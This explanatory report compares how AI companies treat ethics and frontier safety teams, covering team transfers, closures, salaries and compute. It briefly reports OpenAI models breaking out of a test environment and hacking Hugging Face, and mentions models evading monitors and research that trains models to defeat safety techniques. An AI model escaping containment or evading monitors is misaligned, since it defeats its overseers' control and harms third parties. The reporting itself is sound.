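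The Responsible Innovation split looks even smaller when compared with the third row. BTW Media reported that hundreds of other employees worked on AI oversight. If "hundreds" means at least 200, the team of 30 was at most about 13% of the combined total. But that total may include frontier safety staff and people who did the work only part time, and nobody can tell whether it was growing without a figure for an earlier year.

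The first row probably matters most for what each group could do, because a team with its own leader and purpose can decide what to investigate. Google broke up its ethics team but, unlike Twitter, seems to have kept nearly all the people in it (second row).

### The two review councils

Google DeepMind's formal committees don't clearly favour either group. As of March 2026, the company's website listed Lila Ibrahim, its chief operating officer, and Helen King, its vice-president for responsibility, as co-chairs of the Responsibility and Safety Council. The council checks the company's research, projects and outside collaborations against the AI Principles, and advises the teams involved. Shane Legg, a co-founder and the chief AGI scientist, leads the AGI Safety Council, which deals with extreme risks from future systems.

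The Responsibility and Safety Council monitors new risks and reviews assessments of both ethics and safety (Google DeepMind, December 2025). The AGI Safety Council has the narrower job of analysing the risks of AGI and recommending safety measures (Google DeepMind, April 2025). The two councils work closely together. Ethics concerns therefore go to a broad council led by two senior executives, while frontier safety has a specialised council led by a founder.

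Frontier safety has an advantage at the level of senior management and the board. Google also has an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and board members of Alphabet, its parent company. According to Google's *Progress Report*, the council advises the board and management on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI, including technical safety. It also discusses how to spread the benefits widely, which overlaps with the interests of ethics staff. However, Google lists no equivalent governance forum for discrimination or other present harms. A separate Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves the release of models.

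### The responsibility team leaves Google DeepMind

In August 2026 Google began to draw DeepMind, its AI laboratory, further into the rest of the company. Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced the changes on 5 August in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive, and nobody replaced him. Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that this cost the laboratory some of its independence and was part of a shift of power from London to Google's headquarters in California. One of them called it a small step in a gradual trend.

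Three weeks later, the Wall Street Journal's Erin Woo reported that Google would also move the laboratory's roughly 90-person AI responsibility team to global affairs. She had seen an internal email announcing the move, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). The Journal had also seen discussions on an internal message board, according to the free-expression group Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. Google planned the transfer for early September. The published accounts mostly repeat the Journal's story, so they add little confirmation, but the internal email is good evidence that the move was real.

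The team tested models for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. It also studied how people interact with chatbots, including the effects on their minds. These tasks closely match the chemist and psychologist jobs that Google DeepMind had advertised. The team had about 90 people, roughly two to three times as many as the AGI Safety and Alignment Team had in 2024.

Members feared that the move would make their research less independent and weaken their ability to detect threats. They expected to see less of what Gemini's developers were doing, which would make it harder to work out which questions to ask. A chemist who tests a model for weapons risk needs to know which version the company plans to release, what has changed since the last one, and which safeguards are already switched on. A developer may mention such things over lunch, but is less likely to write them up for another division.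 Some members were worried enough to ask for transfers to research teams that were staying in Google DeepMind, but managers refused.

The refusals are evidence that at least some people moved against their will. They are weaker evidence of bad intentions, because a manager who let the most worried specialists leave might have had too few people to do the testing. The staff's fears were predictions made before the transfer.

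Google denied that the change would harm its safety work. According to Blueprint for Free Speech, the company said that many of its teams worked on safety and responsibility, and that bringing the responsibility teams together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products". This is hard to reconcile with the reason Google gave in April 2024 for moving its ethics researchers into the laboratory, which was to put them near the models. Both arrangements have advantages, but Google did not publicly explain why being close to other responsibility staff had come to matter more than being close to the models. It is also unclear how many of the researchers who arrived in 2024 were among those who left in 2026.

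The team may have become more independent of the people who build Google's models but less independent of those who lobby for the company. Google DeepMind builds and releases models, so testers who report to its managers may feel pressure to approve them. Working in a separate division could protect testers from that pressure, and auditors commonly work outside the department they audit. But lobbyists in global affairs have to persuade governments that Google's products need no stricter rules, and a study finding that chatbots harm lonely teenagers would be awkward for them. The Responsible Innovation team had carried out hundreds of reviews a year from within global affairs, so the division can evidently accommodate reviews of the company's own projects. The responsibility team, however, also did research that outsiders might use against Google.

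The team was to keep its access to Google DeepMind's computing resources, according to Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*. This automated news summary is a weak source, but the arrangement is plausible because the team could hardly test large models without compute. Keeping this access would address a practical worry, but it would not replace the daily contact with developers that staff feared losing.

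Daily News also reports that the safety teams working on model behaviour, privacy and security stayed in Google DeepMind. The AGI Safety and Alignment Team was very likely among them, since it studies how models behave and none of the accounts lists it among the teams that moved. The people who change and secure Google's models therefore stayed in the laboratory, while Google moved out a team that mostly assesses what the models could do to the world.

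Google moved frontier safety staff as well as ethics staff away from its models. The 90 people who moved belonged to a team with "responsibility" in its name, but they included specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, whose work was frontier safety by any ordinary definition. Other frontier safety researchers stayed close to the models. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) used "safety" in its headline and "responsibility" in its opening sentence for the same people. None of the accounts gives the number who did each job, so the size of the loss to either group is unknown.

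The transfer would look less damaging if the team still tested new models before release and its findings still reached the Launch Review forum. Google's future safety assessments may offer some evidence of this, such as descriptions of new chemical and biological tests that are as detailed as before. The transfer would look worse if testers saw models later than they used to, or if the company stopped publishing research on how chatbots affect their users.

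Little news of the team has emerged since September. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that staff at DeepMind's London offices have grown frustrated with legally binding limits on what they can tell the public about AI. If the same limits apply to the people who moved, outsiders may not learn for some time whether their fears were justified.

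## How did ethics staff fare at OpenAI and Anthropic?

OpenAI and Anthropic exist partly because of concern about advanced AI. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic because they thought OpenAI was not taking safety seriously enough. If frontier safety staff have an advantage over ethics staff at any AI company, it should be at these two.

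Both companies have had few ethics staff. OpenAI reportedly had one dedicated ethicist, who left in July 2026, and Anthropic's Societal Impacts team had nine members in December 2025. But OpenAI's frontier safety staff have also had setbacks, as the company has closed or reorganised several of the teams it set up to think about advanced AI.

### OpenAI's new safety teams in 2023

OpenAI set up two frontier safety teams in 2023. In July it announced Superalignment, promised the team a fifth of the company's compute, and gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. In October it added Preparedness to deal with dangers such as nuclear threats, according to *OpenAI forms new team to assess ‘catastrophic risks’ of AI* (Roth, 2023).

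Dave Willner, who ran OpenAI's trust and safety department, stepped down in July 2023. By December, the company had stopped looking for a successor and was replacing the department with three teams, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), which summarises a story by The Information. The teams were Superalignment, Preparedness and Safety Systems. Safety Systems was to work on releasing advanced models safely.

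OpenAI's department for everyday abuse lost its separate leadership just as severe risks gained two teams. Trust and safety isn't the same as ethics, but this is the closest OpenAI has come to directly exchanging one kind of work for another. The exchange was incomplete because someone still had to deal with fraud and harassment on ChatGPT, a job that probably fell to Safety Systems.

### What happened to the teams

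| Team | Main task | What OpenAI did | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling AI more capable than people | Closed it in May 2024 | Other research teams |
| AGI Readiness | Judging how ready OpenAI and the world were for AGI | Closed it in October 2024 | The chief economist, Mission Alignment and other teams |
| Mission Alignment | Explaining the company's mission and the effects of AI | Closed it in early 2026 | Other teams, which OpenAI did not name |
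| Preparedness | Testing models for catastrophic risks | Changed its leadership in summer 2026 (closure disputed) | Separate leads for each kind of risk, under the head of safety |

OpenAI closed its Superalignment team less than a year after creating it, when both of the team's leaders had left, and said it would spread the remaining researchers across its other research. Fortune (2024) described a wider shift towards products, with less emphasis on how to develop AGI safely, and cited OpenAI's hiring of a chief financial officer and a chief product officer. Those hires are weak evidence of that shift, since a company growing that fast needs these executives whatever it thinks about safety. The closure is better evidence, because it came well before the end of the team's planned four years.

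Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness policy team, left in October 2024. He wrote at the time that the team's economic researchers would move under the company's new chief economist and that the other members would join various teams. He was also handing some projects to Mission Alignment, which OpenAI had created a month earlier.

OpenAI then closed Mission Alignment too and moved its seven employees to other teams, as Platformer reported in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Any project that had come from AGI Readiness therefore needed a new team for the second time in a year and a half. A spokesperson could not say exactly where the seven had gone, but said they were doing similar work and called the change a routine reorganisation.

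The name of OpenAI's mission alignment team caused some confusion. TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* described the team as the company's internal unit for alignment, which usually means research on making AI systems do what people intend. Data Phoenix reported that OpenAI called it "a support function to help employees and the public understand our mission". OpenAI had a motive to make the closure sound minor, but its description is probably right, because it had a separate Alignment team that was advertising for staff. Explaining the effects of AI to the public is, if anything, closer to ethics work than to frontier safety.

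Of the four teams, only Superalignment clearly did frontier safety research and clearly closed, so it would be misleading to say that four safety teams closed.

### Did OpenAI close Preparedness?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shut down its Preparedness team at the end of July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that the company had given responsibility for biological and cyber risks to senior staff in existing teams, and that nobody seemed to have lost a job. OpenAI reportedly called this "streamlining" before it offered shares to the public. The timing looked bad because weeks earlier some of OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI tools.

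OpenAI denied the story. A spokesperson said that Preparedness still existed and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget corrected an earlier version of the article that had repeated the Financial Times' claim, apologised, and wrote that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report by 18 August, according to Constantin.

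In both accounts, senior specialists are responsible for particular kinds of risk, and nobody leads Preparedness alone now that Scandinaro is no longer its head. The accounts differ on whether the specialists still make up a team. Constantin objected that no single team now had the whole picture, which matters because dangers can combine. A specialist in biology might judge a model's laboratory advice tolerable without knowing that the same model had become good at evading monitors. Jain can put such findings together, since all the leads report to her, but she also has the rest of OpenAI's safety work to run.

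Preparedness has lost its leader, but there's no good evidence that it has lost its staff or its purpose. Its leadership had also changed before. OpenAI moved the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, to another research job in 2024, as Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*, and his successor later left the post to work on health care.

### Safety joins research

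The change at Preparedness followed a larger reorganisation in early July 2026, around the time that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, said he was leaving. WIRED saw a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, previously vice-president of research and head of alignment, became vice-president of research and safety. Jain replaced Heidecke on an interim basis, reporting to Glaese.

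Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, which increased the demands on safety. He wanted safety staff involved earlier and more directly in launch decisions, according to Engadget's Jackson Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, was more pessimistic and placed the change in a long series of safety departures and team closures.

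Like placing ethicists in product teams, the new reporting line lets safety researchers object early. But Glaese is now responsible for both the progress of the research and the safety of the result, and when the two conflict, there is one fewer senior person whose only job is to argue for safety. The choice of Glaese is mildly reassuring because she came from alignment and gained authority in the change.

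The following month, news emerged that Google would do the opposite and move its responsibility team out of Google DeepMind. Both companies said their changes would strengthen safety. Both arguments have some merit, but companies can evidently justify almost any organisational structure on safety grounds.

### OpenAI's ethics lead

Chloé Bakalar joined OpenAI as its AI ethics lead in August 2025. She was previously chief ethicist at Meta, where she spent six years running AI ethics programmes and applying their principles to Facebook and Instagram. At OpenAI she worked mainly on ethical approaches to developing models, how people interact with AI, and the debate over whether machines could be conscious.

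OpenAI's head of ethics left in July 2026 without a public announcement, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*. A single unnamed source familiar with her role told the newspaper that she had been the company's only dedicated ethicist and had not been replaced. OpenAI's published reply did not contradict this. The post was still empty in August 2026.

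OpenAI responded that "AI ethics doesn't live with one owner or team", and that several research teams built ethical considerations into its models. Bakalar herself had said at a conference that ethics was everyone's responsibility and that no AI developer should rely on a single person as its "moral centre".

The two statements support different conclusions. Bakalar was leading the work when she spoke, and she wanted colleagues to share it. Her remark is an argument against having only one ethicist, which a company could address by hiring more. OpenAI used the same idea to explain why it could do without a lead.

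Microsoft made a similar argument when it closed its Ethics and Society team, but it could cite a central office, an accountable executive in each division and a count of the people involved. OpenAI's statement to the Financial Times included nothing comparable. In the same month, OpenAI gave more detail about Preparedness, listing the areas that had research leaders and naming the executive in charge of them. If ethics is spread across its research teams as OpenAI described, the company should be able to say who in each team is responsible and what happens when that person objects to a plan.

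Bakalar left during a broad change of leadership before the expected share sale. Altman's deputy, the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer also left within about a month, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*. Her departure is therefore poor evidence that the company singled out ethics. OpenAI's handling of the vacancies is more revealing, because it left the ethics post empty but hired a new revenue chief from another company and named an interim successor to Heidecke in the same memo that reorganised his teams.

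"Only one ethicist" refers to Bakalar's post, the only one at OpenAI known to be devoted entirely to ethics. Other people there also studied harm to society. The economist Zoë Hitzig worked on ethics and policy questions at OpenAI until early 2026, according to City AM's *Should we be worried that AI’s referees are leaving the pitch?*, and the company had other economic researchers. By the broad definition of ethics staff, OpenAI had several, though it has published no total.

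### Anthropic's Societal Impacts team

Anthropic has never closed its main ethics team, Societal Impacts. Deep Ganguli left Stanford University to start the team and was at first its only member. According to Field (2025), *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, it grew to three people in 2023 and nine by December 2025, when they made up fewer than one in 200 of Anthropic's more than 2,000 employees.

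The team's early papers covered familiar ethics subjects, including discrimination, elections and whether chatbots reflect the opinions of people around the world. Before Anthropic released its chatbot, Claude, in 2023, the team could only test models and guess how people would use them. After the release, it had millions of real conversations but no way to study them while respecting users' privacy.

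Its solution was Clio, a tool that sorts conversations into topics, from building mobile apps to interpreting dreams, and shows staff the patterns instead of what particular users wrote. The team and colleagues who enforce the company's rules used Clio to check Anthropic's monitoring. They found that the company's filters had missed a network of automated accounts using Claude to produce spam, and they published the result. Anthropic then stepped up its detection of coordinated misuse and made Clio part of its safety monitoring. This work's effect on Anthropic is fairly clear, whereas outsiders could not tell whether the well-regarded research published by Twitter's ethics team had changed Twitter's products.

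Clio cannot show what people do after they close the chat. A count of conversations about loneliness, for instance, does not show whether users later called a friend or stopped calling friends. Members considered this a serious limit on their work and planned to add surveys and interviews.

Most of them also told Field that they were short of time and resources. They wanted Anthropic to use their research more, to improve its models and to change particular products. These complaints are credible because they do not flatter the employer. Ganguli said that in four years he had never felt unsupported by the leadership. Such praise deserves more caution, because Anthropic's public relations staff stayed with Field throughout the visit and the team's work is subject to the company's approval. The team had still published some awkward findings, including that people were using Claude to write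 graphic sexual stories.

No published account gives Ganguli's formal reporting line in 2025. Field reports that he met monthly with Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, and that they often discussed how the team could influence Anthropic's products more. He did not speak regularly with Dario Amodei, the chief executive. Amodei once messaged him to suggest studying the economic effects of AI, unaware that the team was already discussing how to do it.

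### The Anthropic Institute

In March 2026, Anthropic put Societal Impacts into a new Anthropic Institute under Jack Clark, a co-founder who had recruited Ganguli. The Institute also took in the Economic Research team and the Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of models' abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. The Decoder reported that the Institute had about 30 people at its launch. If Societal Impacts still had nine members, it made up nearly a third of the Institute.

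This gave the team a co-founder as its senior manager, which few ethics teams elsewhere have had. It also put ethics staff and frontier safety staff in one unit, as Google's responsibility team did. Google placed that team in the division that handles lobbying, whereas Anthropic gave its Public Policy organisation a different head, Sarah Heck, and told the Institute to report candidly on what the company learns. The separation helps, but a candid report about Claude could still embarrass the company that funds the Institute.

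Anthropic has also expanded research on AI's effects on society beyond its Societal Impacts team. The Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude in different places and jobs, grew out of that team's research. According to Anthropic's *Economics*, a separate group now produces it. Hitzig joined the Institute from OpenAI to connect its economic research with model training. More people at Anthropic therefore study effects on society than the nine in Societal Impacts.

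The team now measures how Claude affects the way people think, work and relate to one another, according to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*. It has gathered nearly 81,000 users' views on what they want and fear from AI, and has run a pilot that gave outside researchers access to summary data on how people use Claude. Anthropic lists improving its models and products as one of the team's two main tasks, which members had asked for in 2025, but does not say how often the team's findings have led to a change.

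Discrimination does not appear in that short description, although the team may well still study it. Bakalar's work at OpenAI also emphasized people's relations with AI. Both companies seem to have focused more on the ethical questions that capable, humanlike chatbots raise than on the fairness audits that occupied earlier ethics teams.

### How the team compares with alignment and interpretability

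The alignment team shapes Claude more directly. It develops training methods and data, tests whether models behave honestly, and works out what character the assistant should have, according to Anthropic's *Alignment*. The interpretability team studies how models work internally, as a basis for making them safe. Societal Impacts mostly observes what happens once people are using the product, and Anthropic says it works closely with the policy and safeguards teams. An alignment researcher who dislikes how Claude responds to a grieving user can try to train it differently, while a Societal Impacts researcher usually has to persuade someone else to do so.

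Members of Societal Impacts told Field that they often collaborated with alignment staff, and one of them, Alex Tamkin, moved to the alignment team in 2025. The move left a very small team without an experienced researcher, but it also put someone who knew that team's work among the people who train Claude.

Anthropic's research pages do not give headcounts for the company's alignment, interpretability and Societal Impacts teams. By 1 December 2026, Anthropic's *Research* listed 50 posts for alignment, 35 for interpretability and 30 for Societal Impacts. These counts are a poor guide to team size, because a post can describe a week's work or a year's, and the alignment team also publishes on its own blog. They do show that Anthropic regularly publishes its ethics research. OpenAI's ethics lead had no comparable team.

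### Did safety rise as ethics fell?

At OpenAI, the claim fits 2023 much better than later years. In 2023 the company created two teams for severe risks and let its trust and safety department go. It then closed the more ambitious team within a year, left the other without its own head, and put all its safety teams under an executive who is also responsible for research. A company that was simply moving resources from ethics to frontier safety would have had little reason to make these later changes.

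OpenAI's behaviour is better explained by a reluctance to keep teams that are separate from model development, whatever kind of harm they study. The same explanation fits Microsoft's and Google's treatment of their ethics teams. Frontier safety staff still had advantages over ethics staff. When OpenAI broke up a frontier safety team, the researchers usually had other safety or research teams to join, and senior managers still oversaw the subject, whereas nobody took over Bakalar's post when she left.

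Severe risks could still interrupt OpenAI's main business. After the Hugging Face hack, the company paused training for two weeks and announced new security rules (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Two weeks is a long time for a company racing to release models, so the pause is evidence that executives took the danger seriously. But it followed a public failure, so it is weaker evidence of whether safety staff could have won a similar delay beforehand.

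Anthropic does not fit the claim either, because its ethics team grew and a co-founder became its senior manager. In 2025 its members complained that they were too few and had too little effect on Claude, which is a different problem from being dismissed, as the teams at Twitter and Twitch were.

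## Do the two groups get equal pay and computing power?

In March 2026 Anthropic advertised the same salary range for research engineers in both groups. The jobs are closely matched, but the comparison leaves out company shares and covers only one kind of job.

Frontier safety staff probably use more compute than ethics staff because their experiments need more, though there appears to be no public figure for any ethics team's compute. Safety staff do not always get the compute their employer promises. OpenAI said in 2023 that it would devote a fifth of its compute to controlling future AI, but people who knew the work of the team responsible said the team received far less.

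### Advertised salaries

Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Societal Impacts* (2026) offered $350,000 to $500,000 a year for an ethics post in San Francisco. Its *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) offered the same range for a frontier safety post in the same city. A job board run by the investment firm Accel dates both listings to 6 March 2026. Actual salaries could still differ within that range.

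The equal ranges are less surprising given whom Anthropic wanted to hire. For the Societal Impacts post, it wanted someone who could write good Python code, build data systems and run experiments on models. In a related listing, *Research Scientist, Societal Impacts* (2026), Anthropic asked for a technical background and treated earlier research on societal impacts as a bonus. Anthropic therefore seems to pay the two groups alike when it hires similar people. The equal ranges are weak evidence of what it would pay a sociologist or a philosopher.

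The research scientist post paid $350,000 to $850,000 and was open to junior and senior candidates. For frontier safety, Inference Jobs' *Frontier AI Jobs* lists an engineering post in Anthropic's Frontier Red Team at $320,000 to $850,000. The match is looser because the job titles differ, but there is no sign here that ethics researchers have a lower maximum salary.

Older advertisements don't consistently favor either group. Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Societal Impacts*, an ethics post taken down in June 2025, offered $280,000 to $425,000. Its undated *Research Engineer / Scientist*, an alignment post, offered up to $625,000, which is $200,000 more than the ethics post's maximum. But another undated post on the same alignment team, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, offered up to $340,000, which is $85,000 less than that maximum. Differences in seniority or date could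 easily explain gaps of this size.

The figures for other employers cover frontier safety posts only.

| Post | Group | Advertised salary |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, research engineer or scientist, Societal Impacts | Ethics | $350,000–500,000 |
| Anthropic, research engineer or scientist, Alignment Science | Frontier safety | $350,000–500,000 |
| Anthropic, policy manager for chemical weapons and explosives | Frontier safety | $245,000–285,000 |
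| OpenAI, researcher on biological and chemical risks | Frontier safety | $295,000–445,000 |
| OpenAI, research lead on chemical and biological risk | Frontier safety | $460,000 or more |
| Google DeepMind, frontier safety engineer, London | Frontier safety | $136,000–245,000 |

Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) gives the salary for OpenAI's researcher, Upstarts Media found the more senior post, and Inference Jobs provides the Google DeepMind figure. An ethics engineer at Anthropic would start at least $105,000 above the most that Google DeepMind offered a frontier safety engineer in London, so employer and city can affect pay much more than whether the job is in safety or ethics.

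A fair test for a pay gap at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft would need a matched pair like Anthropic's. Without such a pair, any gap there is unknown. OpenAI would be especially hard to test because it reportedly had only one dedicated ethicist.

### Pay by team and pay by job type

One team can have higher average pay than another even when the company pays everyone in the same job equally. For example, if every engineer earns $400,000 and every social scientist earns $250,000, whichever team they join, the team with the larger share of engineers will have higher average pay.

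| | Frontier safety team | Ethics team |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 8 | 3 |
| Social scientists | 2 | 7 |
| Total salaries | $3,700,000 | $2,950,000 |
| Average salary | $370,000 | $295,000 |

The frontier safety team's average is $75,000 higher, or about 25%, but nobody could get a raise by switching teams. Equal averages can also be misleading: if the ethics team instead had ten engineers earning $370,000 each, the two averages would match, but each of those engineers would earn $30,000 less than an engineer on the frontier safety team.

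These numbers are invented, but ethics teams do tend to include more people from outside engineering. Anthropic's policy manager post shows how much job type can affect pay. Cyber Daily's *5 years of experience required* (2026) reported that the post deals with how AI systems handle information about chemical weapons and explosives, which is clearly frontier safety work. The post's maximum salary was still $65,000 below the minimum for the Societal Impacts engineer.

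An ethics worker could reply that equal pay for each job type doesn't prove that the pay is fair. If people who study people best understand harm to them, a company that pays engineers far more has already judged that expertise to be worth less. The complaint is reasonable, but it is about how employers value different professions, and the policy manager could make it too.

Thinknum, which sells data to investors, looked at 451 open posts at OpenAI in *OpenAI salary data reveals new strategic focus on AI Safety and Security*. It concluded, mainly from average salaries by team, that OpenAI pays a premium in its Security and Safety Systems teams. The premium may be real, but the higher averages could also mean that those teams were hiring more engineers or more senior people. The comparison is with OpenAI's other teams in general, so it doesn't show how pay for safety staff compares with pay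 for ethics staff.

### What advertisements leave out

Company shares are the biggest omission. Anthropic's undated advertisement for an alignment job gave a base salary and said the full package also included shares, benefits and possibly incentive pay. At a company whose value is rising fast, the shares can be worth more than the salary, and two people with the same salary can end up with very different total pay if one joined a year earlier.

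Individual negotiation can widen the differences. Fortune (2024) reported that experienced AI researchers and engineers had received pay packages as high as $10 million, 20 times the top salary in Anthropic's matched pair. Fortune did not report packages for safety and ethics staff separately. Frontier safety researchers may well negotiate better terms, because rival laboratories want people who can train large models. But an ethics engineer with the same skills could also threaten to leave for those laboratories.

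Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, also found that research of every kind made up 12% of Anthropic's open posts and 7% of OpenAI's in early March 2026. Comparisons between the two groups therefore rest on a small share of the jobs these companies advertise. The paper also notes that one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none.

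Employers recruit researchers with computing power as well as money. According to Fortune, large technology companies competed for them partly by offering access to thousands of AI chips.

### Chips, unreleased models and usage data

The two groups need different amounts of compute because they use different methods. One project in Anthropic's undated alignment advertisement is training language models to defeat the company's own safety techniques, to test those techniques. Each attempt requires training a model, and the researchers may need many. A researcher who interviews 30 nurses about a hospital chatbot mostly needs time. A product audit that puts 10,000 questions to a finished model needs some compute, but far less than training a large one.

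There are exceptions on both sides. The alignment advertisement also listed writing questions to test a model's reasoning, which takes little computing power. An ethics team may have to train and compare several versions of a model to learn whether different training data would make it less discriminatory.

Besides chips, staff need access to unreleased models to find problems before launch, when they are easier to fix. Anthropic's alignment team has this access because its work includes assessing models before release. The company's Societal Impacts team evaluates new abilities "as they arise", which suggests that it also sees some models early, though this is less certain.

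Much of the ethics work depends more on usage data, the record of what people do with a product, than on computing power. A team with plenty of chips but no usage data could test how often a model gives bad medical advice, but it could not tell how many users ask for medical advice. Anthropic's Societal Impacts researchers can study real use through Clio, so they may have better access than many frontier safety staff to the data they most need, even if they have far fewer chips.

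### OpenAI's promise

OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for safety work on 5 July 2023, when it announced its Superalignment team. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company said that over four years it would devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to superintelligence alignment, the problem of getting AI systems that are much smarter than people to follow human intentions.

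The plan depended on compute. OpenAI wanted to build an automated researcher about as good at alignment research as a human, then run it on vast numbers of chips to speed up the research. To check its methods, the team would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether its tests detected them. With little compute, the team would have done these checks more slowly and could not have run the automated researcher at the planned scale.

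In the announcement, OpenAI distinguished this frontier safety effort from its existing work on current models and on risks such as misuse, disinformation, bias and discrimination. It publicly promised the new effort a fixed share of its compute but gave no compute figure for any of the existing work, including ethics.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and none of what it secured later. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI's capacity equalled 103,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is about 20,600 H100s, which would have been 5.3% of OpenAI's capacity in 2024 and 1.2% in 2025. The promised amount may have been larger, since "secured" could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

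The team also didn't know when it would get the compute. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a source familiar with the team, who said it was never told which of several schedules applied. The source's three example schedules give very different amounts when applied to Epoch AI's figure for 2023. The last row assumes that the yearly shares add up to 20%.

| Reading of the promise | Chips in each of the first three years | Chips in the fourth year |
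|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20,600 | 20,600 |
| 5% every year | 5,150 | 5,150 |
| 1% or 2% for three years, then the rest | About 1,000–2,100 | About 14,400–17,500 |

### The refused requests

Kahn spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, and all of them said the team never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" compute between budget meetings to start new projects. The sources said that executives routinely turned down Superalignment's flex requests and that Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals. They said Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn.

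The team published some research, including a December 2023 paper on experiments in which a less powerful model successfully controlled a more powerful one, but one source said the shortage blocked its more ambitious ideas. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote after resigning in May 2024 that they had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that it was getting harder to do the research. OODA Loop carried a similar account from a team member, who said OpenAI often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised amount. That person may also have spoken to Kahn, so the two reports may not be independent.

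The sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said it worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Altman returned within days. Another said the team had lacked compute from the start. Sutskever never came back to work afterward, and the sources believed that nobody else on the team had enough influence to win arguments over compute.

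Most of these people were anonymous, and some may have been angry about the closure of the team. But they spoke despite fearing that they would lose their jobs or their shares in OpenAI. Leike's public complaint makes their account considerably stronger, so the shortage itself is well established.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI treated the team worse than its other research teams. Nearly every research team in a fast-growing laboratory wants more chips, and Kahn doesn't report how often OpenAI refused the others. But OpenAI had promised only Superalignment a fifth of its secured compute, and it turned down the team's requests while the team was far below that share.

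In April 2026, Tech Brew recounted a New Yorker report that the team had received only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware. If that estimate counted chips, the team's share of processing power may have been even lower, because older chips are slower.

### Did OpenAI break its promise?

A share of 1% to 2% happens to match the slowest schedule in Kahn's account. Under that schedule, OpenAI could have kept its promise by providing most of the compute in the fourth year, which ends in July 2027. This is a weak defence of how OpenAI treated the team, because OpenAI closed the team after ten months and no later increase could help it.

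OpenAI's defence was that the promise had never been for one team. In 2024, US senators asked in a letter published by Senator Schatz's office whether OpenAI would honour the promise and, if not, what percentage of its compute went to safety research. OpenAI said it would honour the promise, NDTV reported, and so avoided the question about the percentage. Altman then wrote on social media that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company".

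The original announcement partly supports OpenAI. In it, the company assigned the compute to superintelligence alignment, called the new team its "chief basic research bet" on that problem, and said many teams would contribute. But Altman's phrase "safety efforts" was much broader. It could include almost anything that makes ChatGPT less harmful, including work on bias and misuse, which the announcement had listed separately. OpenAI could then count compute it would have used anyway.

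Ethics staff could have gained from the broader wording if OpenAI had used it to give them more chips. A breakdown of compute by team would show whether it did. Superalignment did not get the compute its members reasonably expected, but it is unclear whether OpenAI will have met the literal terms by July 2027.

### Compute for ethics teams

No estimate comparable to the 1% to 2% figure seems to exist for ethics staff. Google's transferred responsibility team would reportedly keep its access to compute, but the report gave no amount. Deng and colleagues found uneven organisational support for responsible AI work across industry, and some interview studies mention limited budgets, but these findings don't measure computing power.

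Frontier safety staff very likely use more compute in total because their experiments require more. This difference alone would not make the division unfair. If a frontier safety team asked for 10,000 chips and received 2,000, while an ethics team asked for 50 and received all of them, the ethics team would be treated better despite having far fewer chips. The share of each group's requests that managers approve would be a better measure of fairness than the totals.

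Even approval rates for compute requests could fail to show a shortage, because staff who expect a refusal may stop asking and plan only studies that need little compute, such as interviews and small audits. An ethics team's modest use of compute could then reflect years of small budgets as well as its choice of methods.

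## Who can reach the executives and stop a release?

Staff who find a serious fault in a product can influence its launch in three ways. They may have informal access to an executive, who is free to ignore the fault they raise. The company may require a review, in which the product team must listen to them before launch but can still go ahead. Or they may have authority over release, which lets them hold the product back themselves or lets a committee do so based on their findings.

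Ethics staff have mostly relied on informal access to executives, although more companies now require the kind of reviews they do. Frontier safety staff at the largest developers have a firmer position because their employers have written down which test results call for stronger safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved a model that did poorly in safety tests. It is unclear who made that decision, so the case is limited evidence of safety staff's authority.

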